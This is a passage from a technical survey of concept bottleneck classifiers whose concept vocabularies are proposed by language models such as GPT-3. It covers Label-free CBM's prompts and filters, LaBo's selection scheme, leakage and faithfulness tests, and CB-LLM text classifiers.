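# Concept vocabularies proposed by language models for interpretable classifiers, and how to test their faithfulness

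## Concept bottlenecks and their vocabularies

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that scores an input on a list of named concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone. A CBM for bird photographs might score each image on "red head" and "striped wing" and predict the species from those two numbers. The list of names is the model's concept vocabulary, and the number attached to each name is a concept score. An ordinary image classifier instead computes thousands of unnamed intermediate numbers from the pixels and uses them to predict the species.

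Researchers were building classifiers of this kind by 2009, for faces and for animals, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, closed most of the gap. They took a standard network, resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and added a training penalty whenever a unit's output differed from a human label for its concept. The resulting model has the form f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into concept scores and f turns the scores into a prediction. For identifying bird species, f was a single linear layer. Their best bird model misidentified 19.9% of test photographs across 200 species, compared with 17.5% for a standard network that did not use the concepts. At grading arthritis in knee x-rays, the concept bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard network.

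That best bird model came from joint training, in which g and f learn together and the designer chooses how much weight to give concept accuracy relative to species accuracy. Koh and colleagues also trained f separately, either on the true concept labels (independent training) or on the outputs of a finished g (sequential training). Both alternatives gave about 24% error. Joint training improves accuracy, but it also lets the concept scores shift in whatever way helps predict the species.

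### A prediction worked by hand

A linear final layer has one weight for each pairing of a concept with a class. To score a class, it multiplies each concept score by the matching weight and adds up the products. It then predicts the class with the highest total. For example, a photograph might show a cardinal, a crested red bird with plain wings, with twigs casting bars of shadow on the wings. The scores and weights in this example are illustrative.

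| Concept | Score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for red-bellied woodpecker | Weight for blue jay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red head | 0.9 | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| Striped wing | 0.8 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Crest | 0.6 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The cardinal's total is 0.9 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2) + 0.6 × 2 = 2.3. The woodpecker gets 1.8 + 2.4 − 1.2 = 3.0 and the blue jay −2.7 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 0.1, so the model predicts a woodpecker. The softmax function, the usual way to convert totals into probabilities, gives the woodpecker 64% and the cardinal 32%.

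A user who looks at the products sees that "striped wing" contributed 2.4 of the woodpecker's 3.0, but finds no stripes in the photograph. The user sets the "striped wing" score to 0, which requires no retraining. The totals become 3.9 for the cardinal, 0.6 for the woodpecker and −1.5 for the blue jay, and the model now predicts a cardinal with a probability of 96%.

The bird models that Koh and colleagues trained jointly or sequentially produce concept scores with no fixed range, so the researchers replaced a wrong score with the 5th or 95th percentile of the values that the unit had produced in training. They also corrected related concepts together, since someone who can see that a wing is red can also see that it isn't black. On the x-rays, supplying the true values of two of the ten concepts cut the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But the same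 kind of correction slightly increased the error in a joint x-ray model that gave concept accuracy very little weight in training, and whose units didn't represent the concepts they were named for.

A sum over three concepts is easy to follow, but Koh and colleagues' bird model had 112 concepts and 200 species, which makes 22,400 weights. Later designs therefore use a sparse final layer, in which most weights are exactly zero. Training adds a penalty on the size of the weights, commonly the "elastic net", which combines the sum of their absolute values with the sum of their squares. The absolute-value part pushes weak weights to zero. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tuned the penalty until each class kept 25 to 35 nonzero weights, which they judged still readable. The average number of nonzero weights per class is called the number of effective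 concepts (NEC).

### Vocabularies from experts

In medicine the vocabulary may already exist. Radiologists grade knee arthritis by looking for signs such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Koh and colleagues started with 18 of these signs and dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training images, leaving ten as their concepts.

Most work on CBMs for birds has relied on a single dataset, CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues introduced in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Its attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds, whose 28 questions, such as the colour of the belly, break down into 312 yes-or-no attributes. The list drew on expertise, but the labels came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Labelling every attribute in every photograph took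 about 3.7 million labels.

Those labels are noisy. One worker may call a belly red where another calls it rufous. In *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014) measured how this noise affects species identification. If every answer matches the reference description of the species, about eight yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one species from 200. With real workers' answers, the same procedure stalled at around 20% accuracy, which recovered only once the researchers modelled how people err.

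Koh and colleagues reduced the noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If workers marked more than half of the crows in the data as having black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then kept only attributes present in at least ten species, which left the 112 that later papers commonly use. The vote removes many mistakes, but it also means that a label may not match the individual photograph. A brown female cardinal is labelled "red" if most of the cardinals in the data are red males, and a bird facing away is still labelled with its species' belly colour. Because the species determines every concept label, a unit could score perfectly on "black wings" by recognising crows.

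In *COCO Attributes*, Patterson and Hays (2016) report labelling costs for a different collection of everyday photographs. They paid about $7,240, or 36 cents an object, to have three workers label each of 20,112 objects with 196 attributes, and estimated that some 285,000 objects would cost $102,600. At the same rate, labelling the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, would cost about $460,000. These figures are based on crowd wages, and radiologists cost more. Adding a concept to the list later also requires a new round of labelling.

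### Scoring a phrase without labels

A designer can replace annotators with a vision-language model, which learns from images and text together and can score an image on a phrase for which nobody has labelled any examples. The usual choice is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet.

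CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other turns a text into a vector with the same number of entries. Training compares every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusts both networks so that the vectors of true pairs point in similar directions and those of false pairs do not. CLIP measures this agreement by cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result runs from −1 to 1. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example. If an image had the vector (3, 4) and the phrase "red head" had the vector (4, 3), their similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A phrase with the vector (−4, 3) would have a similarity of 0 to the same image.

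Any phrase has a vector, so any phrase can serve as a concept. Its similarity to an image can go straight into the final layer as the concept score, or it can replace a human annotation as a "surrogate label" for training a separate concept layer. The similarity is not a probability and has no natural cut-off between "present" and "absent". In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, for instance, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) first rescale similarities by their mean and spread over the training images. A deeper limitation is that the vectors are trained only to match whole texts with whole images, so nothing requires the vector for "red head" to respond to heads rather than to the sort of picture that people caption with those words.

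In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) combined CLIP with an existing source of concept names. They leave a trained image network unchanged and represent each concept as a direction in that network's vector space. Where labelled examples exist, they find the direction by separating 50 images that show the concept from 50 that don't. Where none exist and the network is CLIP's image encoder, they use CLIP's text vector for the concept's name as the direction. An image's concept score measures how far its vector points in that direction, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class from these scores.

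The names came from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph that stores facts such as "a cat has whiskers". Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up every class and collected the terms linked to it by five relations: what it has, what it is, what it is part of, what properties it has and what it is made of. This gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of ten everyday classes, and 527 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. With these concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.3%, compared with 77.7% for a bank of 170 concepts learned from labelled images and 88.8% for the original network. On CIFAR-100 the three figures were 60.0%, 52.0% and 70.1%. The ConceptNet lists were longer than the labelled bank, particularly for CIFAR-100, so the gain may come as much from the number of concepts as from their quality. The researchers also warned that CLIP is less reliable on specialised concepts such as the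 "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in melanoma.

A CBM of this kind also lets users edit the whole model, whereas correcting a score fixes only one prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on skewed data. For example, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, while the test photographs had none. Thirty volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and deleted those that made no sense to them. Average accuracy on the affected classes rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, but deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. The names evidently described the units behind them accurately enough to guide the volunteers, at least for concepts as plain as a cat.

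ConceptNet was an intermediate step. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) includes it among outside sources of concepts, along with a set of 20,000 common English words and the language model GPT-3. By then, Label-free CBM and a similar system called LaBo were already using language models to name their concepts.

### Relevance, grounding and reliance

A list of sensible concept names next to a correct prediction is an explanation only if the model meets three conditions, and a model can fail any one of them while meeting the other two.

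A vocabulary is relevant if its concepts distinguish the classes. Suppose a model has to tell cardinals from blue jays with the vocabulary "crest" and "perched on a branch". Even if each unit detects exactly the concept it is named after, and the final layer uses nothing else, the model will do little better than guessing, because both species have crests and both perch on branches.

A unit is grounded if it responds to the concept it is named after. "Red head" is an excellent concept for separating cardinals from blue jays. Suppose the final layer was trained on true concept labels, as in independent training, so that its weight for "red head" reflects what red heads indicate. If the unit responds to red anywhere in the picture, the model will still classify a blue jay at a red feeder as a cardinal. The concept list is right and the final layer uses the score as a measure of whether the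 head is red, but the score is wrong.

Reliance concerns the step from scores to class, and whether the prediction depends on what the concept means or on other information in its score. Suppose the "red head" unit correctly gives high scores to birds with red heads and low scores to all others, but gives cardinals 0.91 and red-bellied woodpeckers 0.97 because of some difference in the background. The final layer can use that gap of 0.06 to separate the two species. The user will see "red head" as the explanation, but both birds have red heads, so this cannot be the reason for choosing one over the other.

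Faithfulness here means both grounding and reliance, and even human labels don't guarantee it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the outputs of concept units back to image regions in a CBM with an expert vocabulary, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Koh and colleagues' bird model had an average concept error of only about 3%, but the labels used to measure that error are determined by species alone, so a low error doesn't show whether a unit detects wings or crows.

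### Leakage

The gap between 0.91 and 0.97 is an example of leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the class that isn't part of the concepts' meanings. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an example in which the task is to tell odd digits from even ones, the only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contain no 4s or 5s. Neither concept is ever present, so a model that predicts better from graded scores than from yes-or-no answers must be using something other than the concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar test on artificial data whose concepts reveal nothing about the class. The classifier reached high accuracy with graded scores, but its accuracy fell to near 0.5, which is chance, when the scores were rounded to yes or no.

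*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this comparison into a formula. Write y for the class, c for the yes-or-no concept values and ĉ for the graded scores. Leakage is then

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H stands for the uncertainty that remains about the class, in bits. If cardinals and red-bellied woodpeckers are equally common and "red head" is the only concept, a yes leaves one bit of uncertainty between them. The decimals 0.91 and 0.97 remove it entirely, so the leakage is one bit.

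*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage of information about the task from leakage of information about other concepts, as when the score for "red head" also reflects whether the bird has a crest. By that paper's definition, a model that learns its concepts separately from the task and rounds every score to yes or no cannot leak. *Promises and Pitfalls*, however, warns that leakage may persist whatever form the scores take. With hundreds of concepts, the pattern of wrong yes-or-no answers could itself identify a species. The formula above cannot show whether this happens, because it uses the yes-or-no values as its baseline and so counts any information they carry as harmless.

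*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage is not necessarily a defect, because real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete and a model confined to an incomplete list has to get the missing information from somewhere. Its test model had 22 units tied to concepts and 500 free ones, which left ample room for leakage, yet leaky models did not score as less interpretable on traditional measures. The paper also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that experts often give partial reasons too. This is a fair defence of using such models, but a weaker defence of their explanations, because a user who sees only "red head" cannot tell how much of the prediction depends on information the name leaves out.

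## Concepts proposed from class names

A language model can describe a cardinal without a photograph because its training text contains many descriptions of birds. A designer who has only a list of class names can therefore ask the model for a concept vocabulary. Label-free CBM and LaBo did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.

### The prompts of Label-free CBM

Oikarinen and colleagues sent GPT-3 three prompts for every class, each with the class name at the end:

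- "List the most important features for recognizing something as a ..."
- "List the things most commonly seen around a ..."
- "Give superclasses for the word ..."

Each prompt opens with two examples that show GPT-3 what an answer should look like. The features prompt describes a goldfish ("bright orange color", "a small mouth") and a beer glass. For a tench, a freshwater fish, the surroundings prompt lists a pond, a net, a rod, a hook and bait, and the superclass prompt gives "fish", "vertebrate" and "animal". The examples stay the same for every dataset, so a new task needs only its class names.

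GPT-3's answers vary from run to run, so the researchers ran each prompt twice and pooled the results. ImageNet's 1,000 classes produced 9,087 raw concepts. The researchers used only the features prompt for CUB's bird classes. The resulting models were slightly more accurate than models built on ConceptNet terms, except on CUB, where ConceptNet failed because it has no entries for most species names.

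### Five filters

Raw concept lists contain duplicates, class names and phrases that fit none of the pictures. Label-free CBM passes these lists through five filters. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, GPT-3 produced 177 concepts, and the filters kept 142.

| Filter | A concept goes if ... | Examples removed from the CIFAR-10 list | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
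| Similarity to a class | its similarity to any class name exceeds 0.85 | "a cat", "cars", "vehicle", "animal", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Similarity to another concept | its similarity to a concept already on the list exceeds 0.9 | "4 wheels" (the list has "four wheels"), "the ocean" (it has "the sea") | 154 |
| Presence in the images | its five best-matching images have an average CLIP similarity below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" | 147 |
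| Quality of the learned unit | the trained unit's agreement with CLIP is below 0.45 | "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a wheel" | 142 |

The second and third filters combine cosine similarities from two text encoders, CLIP's and one trained only on text. The fourth filter's threshold is 0.26 for CUB and 0.28 for ImageNet and Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. It is lower for CIFAR, partly because CLIP responds weakly to CIFAR's tiny images. Oikarinen and colleagues chose most of the thresholds by trial and error, looking for explanations that read well.

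Some of the removals are odd. The fourth filter, which tests whether a concept is present in the images, removed "legs", although CIFAR-10 contains many horses, deer and dogs. This filter evidently measures how strongly CLIP responds to a phrase, which is only a rough guide to what is in the picture. The last filter removed "a wheel", although the ten classes include automobiles and trucks. The second filter removed "animal" for being too close to "dog", although "animal" separates six of the classes from the other four.

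### From phrases to units

The fifth filter comes after training, because it judges the units and not the phrases. Label-free CBM begins with an ordinary image network that someone has already trained, and leaves it unchanged. A new layer multiplies the network's output vector by a matrix with one row per concept, which gives one score per concept. No human labels exist for these scores, so CLIP supplies surrogate labels. For each concept, CLIP's similarities to all the training images form a column of numbers, P, and the new unit's scores for the same images form another column, q. Training adjusts the matrix to maximise

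sim(q, P) = (q̄³ · P̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ ‖P̄³‖).

The bars mean that each column is first standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula then cubes every entry and takes the cosine similarity of the two columns. Cubing turns 3 into 27 but leaves 1 unchanged, so the result depends mostly on the images in which the concept stands out. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and the fifth filter drops any unit whose similarity stays below 0.45 on images held back from training.

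This filter is the closest thing in the procedure to a check on grounding, but it tests units against CLIP's scores. If CLIP's score for "red head" depends on the kind of picture rather than the head, a unit that depends on the same thing will pass.

The final layer is sparse, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. On ImageNet, 34,550 of its 4.5 million weights are nonzero. Because the layer uses standardised scores, a concept with a below-average score can also count as evidence, and the explanations mark such concepts with "NOT". For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most to the prediction, and "NOT a rosy breast" also supported it.

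Accuracy was modestly lower than the original network's. The ImageNet model reached 71.95%, compared with 76.13% for the original network and 74.35% for the original network with an equally sparse final layer. On CUB, accuracy was 74.31% without using any of the dataset's own attributes, compared with 76.70% for the original network.

### Accuracy with the filters off

Oikarinen and colleagues then retrained the models with one filter switched off at a time. With all five filters, the ImageNet model had 4,380 concepts and an accuracy of 71.89%. Accuracy stayed between 71.88% and 71.93% when they switched off the length, class-name, presence or unit-quality filter. It fell to 70.90% without the near-duplicate filter, but the list had grown to 6,515 concepts and they couldn't make that model as sparse as the others. They suspect that the optimiser worked poorly with so many concepts. On CIFAR-10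 they could also switch off all five filters at once, and accuracy rose slightly, from 86.26% to 86.56%.

Filtering changed the explanations far more than the accuracy. In the unfiltered CIFAR-10 model, the three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car". "Bed" also had a small positive weight, although CIFAR-10 has no beds. In the filtered model, the largest weights were on four wheels and a steering wheel. A user would learn something from the filtered model and almost nothing from the unfiltered one, but the unfiltered model was 0.3 percentage points more accurate. This suggests that accuracy does not measure the quality of a vocabulary.

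The filters were meant to improve the explanations, so stable accuracy doesn't count against them. Accuracy could still be a reasonable measure if the sparse layer picks out the good concepts and ignores the rest, since a few bad concepts would then do no harm. That may be true of ImageNet, where each class uses about 35 concepts out of thousands, but it isn't true of the automobile class, whose bad concepts received the largest weights.

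In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) added several hundred concepts for broad categories such as "dog" to Label-free CBM's vocabulary. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 71.95% to 72.09% on ImageNet and from 74.31% to 74.39% on CUB. They attribute this to the sparse layer, which uses only a few concepts per class however many are available.

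In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut a vocabulary of 4,751 ImageNet concepts to 500 and retrained their model. Accuracy was 69.3% with the concepts most strongly associated with the class names and 64.7% with a random selection. At 3,000 concepts, the random selection was slightly ahead, with 81.5% against 80.9%, and the full list gave 81.7%. On CUB, the gap was much wider for short lists. With 50 of the 370 concepts, the ranked list reached 38.6% and the random one 10.9%, but at 200 concepts the random list led by five points. Accuracy therefore reflects the choice of concepts when there are few of them, but most vocabularies from language models are long enough that a poor choice would not show in the accuracy.

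### Missing concepts and specialist domains

The filters can only remove concepts, so they cannot add any that GPT-3 omits. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 sometimes fails to name important concepts for a class and that automatic generation may lack the knowledge a domain requires, so they suggest using it alongside a human expert. They found that reweighting concepts could not fix some of the ImageNet model's mistakes, because no concept in the vocabulary distinguished the classes it confused. For example, the model mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider. They also note that two snake species may differ only in fine patterns that are hard to put into words. A better language model would not solve that problem, because the concepts would still be short phrases.

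The method also works best on the kinds of image that CLIP handles well. For small specialised datasets, such as medical ones, that already have concept labels, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the older methods, which learn directly from those labels.

The contents of the vocabulary depend partly on chance. When the researchers regenerated the ImageNet concepts from scratch, they got 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. Accuracy barely changed, from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the explanations for the same photographs used partly different concepts, with different contributions. Shi and colleagues have since measured this variation by generating a CIFAR-100 vocabulary five times with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a later OpenAI model. They counted two concepts as the same if their sentence vectors had a similarity above 0.75. For each pair of lists, they divided the number of matched concepts by the number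 of distinct concepts across both lists. The average over all ten pairs was 0.48. Two lists of 100 concepts with that overlap would share about 65. The other 35 on each list would be specific to that run, and a user couldn't identify them from the finished explanation.

### LaBo: many candidates, then a selection

LaBo generates far more text than it needs and then searches it for a good subset. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) used five prompts to ask GPT-3 what a class looks like and to describe its appearance, colour, pattern and shape. They collected 500 sentences per class, which took about five minutes and cost about 20 cents. A smaller language model, T5, then split the sentences into phrases. For example, it extracted "brown" and "white chest" from a sentence about a brown hen with a white chest. The researchers split 500 sentences by hand to train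 T5 for this task.

Two rules remove class names. The first replaces a class name within a phrase with a general term, so "leaves of the orange dahlia" becomes "leaves of the flower". The second deletes any phrase that contains all the words of a multi-word class name in a different order, such as "a cake made of carrot", which is no use as an explanation for carrot cake.

LaBo then chooses, by default, 50 phrases for each class. Let S be all the candidates for a class and C the phrases chosen from them. The selection maximises

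F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(s, c),

where the first sum runs over the chosen phrases c and the second over all candidates s. The second sum measures coverage. For each candidate, it takes the cosine similarity φ to the most similar chosen phrase. The total is high when every candidate has a close relative among the chosen ones, and a second phrase about black wings adds little once the first is in. Because of these diminishing returns, a simple procedure that always adds the best remaining phrase is guaranteed to come within a fixed fraction of the best possible total.

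D(c) measures discriminability, meaning how far a phrase singles out particular classes. LaBo averages the phrase's CLIP similarity over the training images of each class, then divides each average by the sum over all classes. The results are shares p that add up to 1, and

D(c) = Σ p ln p.

The score is highest, at 0, when one class has the whole share, and lowest when all classes have equal shares. With three classes, the minimum is −ln 3 = −1.099. A phrase with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.18 − 0.46 = −0.64, well above the minimum.

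CLIP similarities rarely produce such uneven shares, because they occupy a narrow range. For instance, Label-free CBM's thresholds for a concept's best-matching images all lie between 0.25 and 0.28. Suppose a phrase has an average similarity of 0.28 to cardinals, 0.22 to woodpeckers and 0.22 to blue jays. The shares are 0.39, 0.31 and 0.31, and D(c) is −1.092, only 0.007 above the score of a phrase that fits all three birds equally well. The order is still correct, but the margin is so small that α has to be large for discriminability to affect the choice. Yang and colleagues tuned both weights for each dataset and chose values of ten million or more for α and about 0 to 15 for β.

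Another limitation is that D(c) measures how uneven the shares are, but not which class has the largest one. A phrase that GPT-3 proposed for cardinals scores just as well if CLIP matches it mainly with blue jays instead of cardinals.

In the final layer, the weight between a phrase and a class starts higher if GPT-3 proposed the phrase for that class, and training then adjusts the weights. A softmax makes every weight positive, so an ImageNet prediction is a sum over all 50,000 phrases, of which a user sees the top few.

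### LaBo's accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe, a classifier fitted to CLIP's image vectors without using concepts. They averaged the results over 11 datasets, whose subjects include food, aircraft and skin lesions.

| Training images per class | LaBo | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.35% | 51.69% |
| 4 | 72.08% | 72.33% |
| 16 | 79.11% | 81.53% |
| All | 85.72% | 87.38% |

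With one image per class, LaBo leads the probe by 11.7 points. The comparison isn't quite even, since LaBo also has GPT-3's descriptions of every class, while the probe has only the image. Still, the lead shows that the descriptions contain useful information. The lead disappears when the descriptions aren't useful. GPT-3's knowledge of flowers turned out to be largely non-visual, and on the flower dataset LaBo reached 82.1% with one image per class, compared with 88.1% for the probe.

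The content of the vocabulary matters less as the number of training images grows. Randomly chosen phrases gave 59.2% accuracy with one image per class, against 63.0% for LaBo's selection, but with all the training data the figures were 85.1% and 85.7%. The size of the language model also mattered less with more data. On ImageNet with one image per class, concepts from the smallest GPT-3 (2.7 billion parameters) gave 43.1% and concepts from the largest (175 billion) gave 51.1%, but with all the data both gave 84.0%. Leaving the class names in the phrases also helped little, with gains on five datasets ranging from almost nothing to 1.8 points at 16 images per class.

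These results fit the filter experiments on Label-free CBM. Good descriptions supply some of the information that is missing when there are few labelled images. With many labelled images, the final layer can learn a combination of scores that works well from almost any long list of phrases.

### What goes wrong in the lists

Many of the phrases that reach the finished models are poor explanations, and they are poor in different ways.

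Some proposed concepts describe things a photograph cannot show. One of LaBo's three highest-weighted concepts for the arctic tern is that it breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia, and one of the top three for the Barberton daisy is that it is named after a city. Crowd workers judged 4.8% of LaBo's top concepts to be non-visual. These concepts get scores like all the others, but a picture of a bird does not show its breeding range. If the score helps to identify arctic terns, it must be responding to something else, such as the kind of picture that accompanies text about Greenland. A non-visual concept therefore cannot be grounded, however well the model performs.

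Some proposed concepts are false or describe the wrong thing. LaBo's concepts for the Barberton daisy include the scientific name of the dandelion. GPT-3 described birds when asked about the flower "bird of paradise", and a bishop when asked about the flower "bishop of Llandaff". Yang and colleagues reduced such mistakes by adding a general term, such as "flower", after each class name in the prompt.

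Generic concepts apply to too many classes to tell them apart. LaBo's top three concepts for an airplane include "versatile vehicle" and "amazing". Label-free CBM's superclass prompt encourages such terms because its worked examples include "animal" and "object". In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) remove generic concepts automatically. They use a vision-language model whose vectors lie in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Training places general terms near the centre and specific ones further out, so they delete every concept within a set distance of the centre, about a fifth of the list. On photographs of scenes, this raised accuracy for a given number of concepts, mainly in their own hyperbolic model and only a little in an ordinary CBM.

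GPT-3 words concepts inconsistently because it answers for one class at a time. It may call the same marking "a black cap" on one bird and "a black crown" on another. The evidence for that marking is then split between two units, and a user who compares the two species sees a difference that does not exist. The filter for near-duplicates catches "4 wheels" and "four wheels", but no similarity threshold can reliably separate synonyms from fine distinctions. Uyterlinde and colleagues give the example of a "white undertail covert" and a "white undertail feather". The phrases are close in meaning, so their vectors are probably close too, but the difference between them may be what distinguishes two species.

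Some concepts restate the class name. They can be relevant and grounded but give the user no information beyond the prediction. The Places365 vocabulary of Label-free CBM contains "the word 'bakery' in the name", and bakeries are one of the classes. In Shi and colleagues' model, the concept "a sign that says barbershop" led to a prediction of "barbershop" for a photograph with no such sign. Deleting the concept from the model's representation of that class corrected the prediction. Both phrases are long enough for their vectors to differ from that of the class name, so the similarity filter, with its 0.85 threshold, doesn't remove them. A text search for the class name would find them, but it would miss "a car" as a concept for "automobile", which the similarity filter does remove.

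Finally, a concept may describe the setting instead of the object. The surroundings prompt asks for such concepts, and its worked example for GPT-3 lists fishing tackle for "tench". Setting concepts also appear without such a prompt. For example, LaBo's highest-weighted concept for surfing is "deep blue color". In a dataset of scenes, the surroundings are the subject, and a unit for "a rod" may detect fishing rods perfectly well. But a model that recognises a tench by the rod is liable to fail on a photo of the fish in a pond.

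### Fixing the attributes first

Several of these faults come from letting the language model choose new terms for every class. Researchers can instead fix a list of attributes first and have the model fill in a value for each class. One framework for CUB uses 22 attributes, including head colour, head pattern and bill colour, and guides GPT-4 with a few examples. Every species then has an entry for every attribute, in the same wording.

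Shared wording improves grounding as well as readability, because a unit whose concept belongs to only one species can succeed in training by recognising the species. With the 22 attributes, each concept had 144 training images on average, up from 60. The unit for "brown wings" had fitted a single species before the prompt was changed, but afterwards its highest scores went to brown-winged birds of several species.

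Like the 28 questions in the bird identification tool behind CUB's attributes, this form depends on someone knowing which questions to ask. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (2025) also automates the choice of questions. A language model generates concepts freely for each class, then summarises them into one set of attributes for all classes. The prediction for a class depends only on that class's descriptions under these attributes, which is meant to stop the model from relying on spurious cues from other classes. Adding a class requires only writing its descriptions under the same attributes.

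Shi and colleagues compared this system with LaBo on datasets for which neither had received any training images. This system was more accurate on birds (25.0% vs. 16.2%) and food (75.4% vs. 54.0%), but about equal on CIFAR-100 (43.1% vs. 43.4%). The two systems differ in more than their vocabularies, so the attributes may not account for the whole gain.

Concepts written in a consistent attribute form can still describe things that no photograph shows. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks the entries of a vocabulary in this form by a score that rewards relevance and penalises redundancy. The entries "habit: is timid", "medicinal property: is warm or hot" and "feeling: is sexy" all rank above "parts: has four wheels". A designer who wants visual concepts has to leave out headings such as "medicinal property".

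### What 2026 systems inherit

Much of the work published in 2026 still relies on the 2023 Label-free CBM method. Shi and colleagues use all three of its prompts with the original worked examples, including goldfish and tench, and keep its 30-character limit and similarity thresholds of 0.85 and 0.9. Xie and colleagues give GPT-4 the features and surroundings prompts to propose concepts for their broad categories, then apply the filters for length, similarity to a class and presence in the images. For the original classes of their four datasets, they reuse the 2023 vocabularies so that their accuracy can be compared with earlier results. Uyterlinde and colleagues also reuse the published vocabularies for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and run the old prompts and similarity filters only for a dataset that had no published list.

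*Concepts from Representations* (2026) follows LaBo in replacing a specific class name with a broader one, such as "bird" for a species. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) instead discards any concept that contains a class name, then removes near-duplicates, again at a threshold of 0.9.

Reusing a vocabulary makes models easier to compare, because two models with the same concepts differ only in how they use those concepts. But it also carries faults in lists from GPT-3 into models built years later, when far more capable language models are available. Most of these papers compare accuracy first, and accuracy gives little reason to replace the lists.

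## Concepts proposed from dataset descriptions and data

A language model can work out what to describe from a class name such as "cardinal", but many class names are ambiguous or give too little information. "Positive" could refer to a film review, a blood test or an electric charge, and Label-free CBM's prompt would become "List the most important features for recognizing something as a positive". "Readmitted" is clearer, but it names something that happened after a patient went home, while the classifier's only input is the doctor's discharge note. The word alone doesn't indicate what to look for in the note.

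A designer can add a description of the dataset, labelled examples, or both to the prompt. The description turns "positive" into "a positive film review", and language models have plenty of information about film reviews. Labelled examples add more, because they show how the classes differ, including in ways that nobody thought to describe. Some image systems combine a task description with data. For example, in *Concepts from Representations*, a language model summarises descriptions of the 20 images in which a candidate concept is strongest, and its prompt names the task, such as "bird species classification".

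### CB-LLM: a description of each class

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) used descriptions alone to generate concepts for their text classifiers, called CB-LLMs. They sent ChatGPT one prompt per class. For the negative class of SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, they asked for features "often present in a negative movie rating", gave four examples written by a person, such as "Lack of emotional impact", and requested 100 more. For Yelp reviews, they also explained that negative means one or two stars and listed 12 kinds of business, from food to parking.

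| Dataset | Classes | Features requested per class | Concepts | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 100 | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 100 | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News (news stories) | 4 | 50 | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 30 | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

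For every dataset except Yelp, the number of concepts is exactly the number requested plus the four examples for each class. It therefore seems that the human-written examples stay in the vocabulary and that no filter removes any concepts. One human-written example is "Overpriced", which Sun and colleagues later delete to show that users can edit the model.

The next step is to score every training text on every concept. Asking a language model about each pair would take more than 266 million questions for DBpedia's 560,000 texts and 476 concepts. Sun and colleagues instead use a sentence-embedding model to turn each text and each concept into a vector, then multiply each text's vector by each concept's. This took 1.7 hours for all of DBpedia, while labeling just 1,000 texts with Llama 3 8B, a small language model, took 8.8 hours.

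Similarity between vectors is a crude measure, so the researchers correct the scores with the class labels. Write s for the similarity between a text and a concept. The corrected score is

- s, if s is positive and ChatGPT proposed the concept for the text's own class
- 0, otherwise.

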